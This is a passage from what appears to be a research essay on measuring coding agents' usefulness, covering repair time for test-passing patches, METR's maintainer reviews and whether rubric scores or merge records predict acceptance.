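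time to review + time to repair < time to write from scratch

Writing the code from scratch took the original developers 78 minutes on average. If a test-passing draft needs 26 minutes of repairs, it saves time as long as instructing the agent and checking its work take less than 52 minutes. With 42 minutes of repairs, the limit is 36 minutes. The drafts were apparently worth having if checking them was quick. The estimates are rough and came from METR's staff, who did not write the original code.

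The rejections matter for two reasons. The maintainers in METR's later study rated about 40% of the test-passing patches as less than 80% of the way to mergeable, so many needed more than minor fixes. Checking patches can also take a lot of time. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers, including those of stdlib-js and Hypothesis, worked more slowly when they used AI. The result may well be different with newer models. As a more direct test, METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, including every round of review.

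A rubric score doesn't supply this information. METR describes three of the pull requests in detail:

| Task | Developers' tests | Kinds of fault | Estimated repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a string without splitting emoji (stdlib-js) | Passed | 4 of 5 | 15 minutes |
| Support type aliases (Hypothesis) | Failed | 3 of 5 | 20 minutes |
| Apply a function to every element of an array (stdlib-js) | Passed | 3 of 5 | 30 minutes |

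The pull request with the most kinds of fault was the quickest to repair. The pull request that failed the tests took less time to repair than one that passed, because its main fault was a missing check of a few lines. Without that check, the agent's code ignored any custom rule that a user had registered for an alias. The array function worked, but its tests, documentation and formatting all needed work.

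Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they illustrate why a benchmark meant to measure usefulness to a supervising developer should record repair time directly. A grader could estimate it for each fault, and researchers could check the estimates by timing people as they make the repairs.

### Do the separate scores predict merging?

If scores for environment, tests and code are valid, maintainers should be more likely to approve work that scores higher. A brief search found no study that compares such scores with independent merge decisions. The reasons for rejection in METR's later study don't provide this comparison, because the maintainer who gave the reason also made the decision.

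*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, comes closest to testing whether experts would accept work that scores well. It includes 40 pairs of fixes, each by the same agent for the same project, of which the project merged one and rejected the other. When a judge compared the two fixes in each pair, its choice matched the project's decision more often than any single measured feature did. The project merged the smaller fix in 23 pairs and the fix with the larger share of deleted lines in 24, where chance would give about 20. The judge seemed to respond to whether a fix added machinery that the problem didn't require. This gives some support to rubrics that mark scope by reading the patch instead of counting its lines. But the judge only chose between patches and didn't score each dimension separately, so the result doesn't show which dimension matters most.

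In *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026), a language model scored agents' pull requests from 0 to 5 on five aspects, including code quality and scope. A reviewer then decided whether each one was ready to merge, without knowing which version of the agent had produced it. With eight tasks and one reviewer, the study is too small to show which aspects predict the reviewer's decision. The paper describes its reliance on a single reviewer as a weakness.

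Real merge records are plentiful, but they are a poor substitute for an expert's judgement because projects differ widely in what they accept. In *Merged, Not Measured*, about a fifth of the fixes came from projects that had merged less than 40% of agents' other pull requests, and another fifth came from projects that had merged more than 91%. A mediocre patch may have a better chance of being merged in a lenient project than a good patch has in a strict one.

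Some merges also happen too fast for careful review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of the pull requests that agents wrote to speed up code and 65% of those that people wrote. The median time to merge was about two minutes for the agents' work and 2.65 hours for people's. Reviewers' reactions can be misleading too. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) found that agents' pull requests repeated more code than people's, but that reviewers responded to them in more neutral or positive terms.

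METR's patches would make a better test. Maintainers have already judged 265 that passed the tests, under similar conditions and without knowing who wrote them. A researcher could have SWE-Judge score those patches on its scale for isolated code tasks, without giving it the maintainers' decisions, and then check whether accepted patches outscored rejected ones for the same issue. This would require no new agent runs or reviews.

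Comparing the scores with the decisions of METR's maintainers would mainly test the static score. A patch that passes all the benchmark's tests gets full dynamic marks, so accepted and rejected patches could differ only in the marks SWE-Judge gives after reading the code. Even an ideal score would sometimes fail to match the maintainers' decisions, because they rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that had already been merged. Testing the marks for agents' tests would require new reviews, because METR told its maintainers to ignore those tests. Testing the environment score would require a different kind of expert decision, such as whether a developer who has to work on the project would keep the agent's setup or start again.
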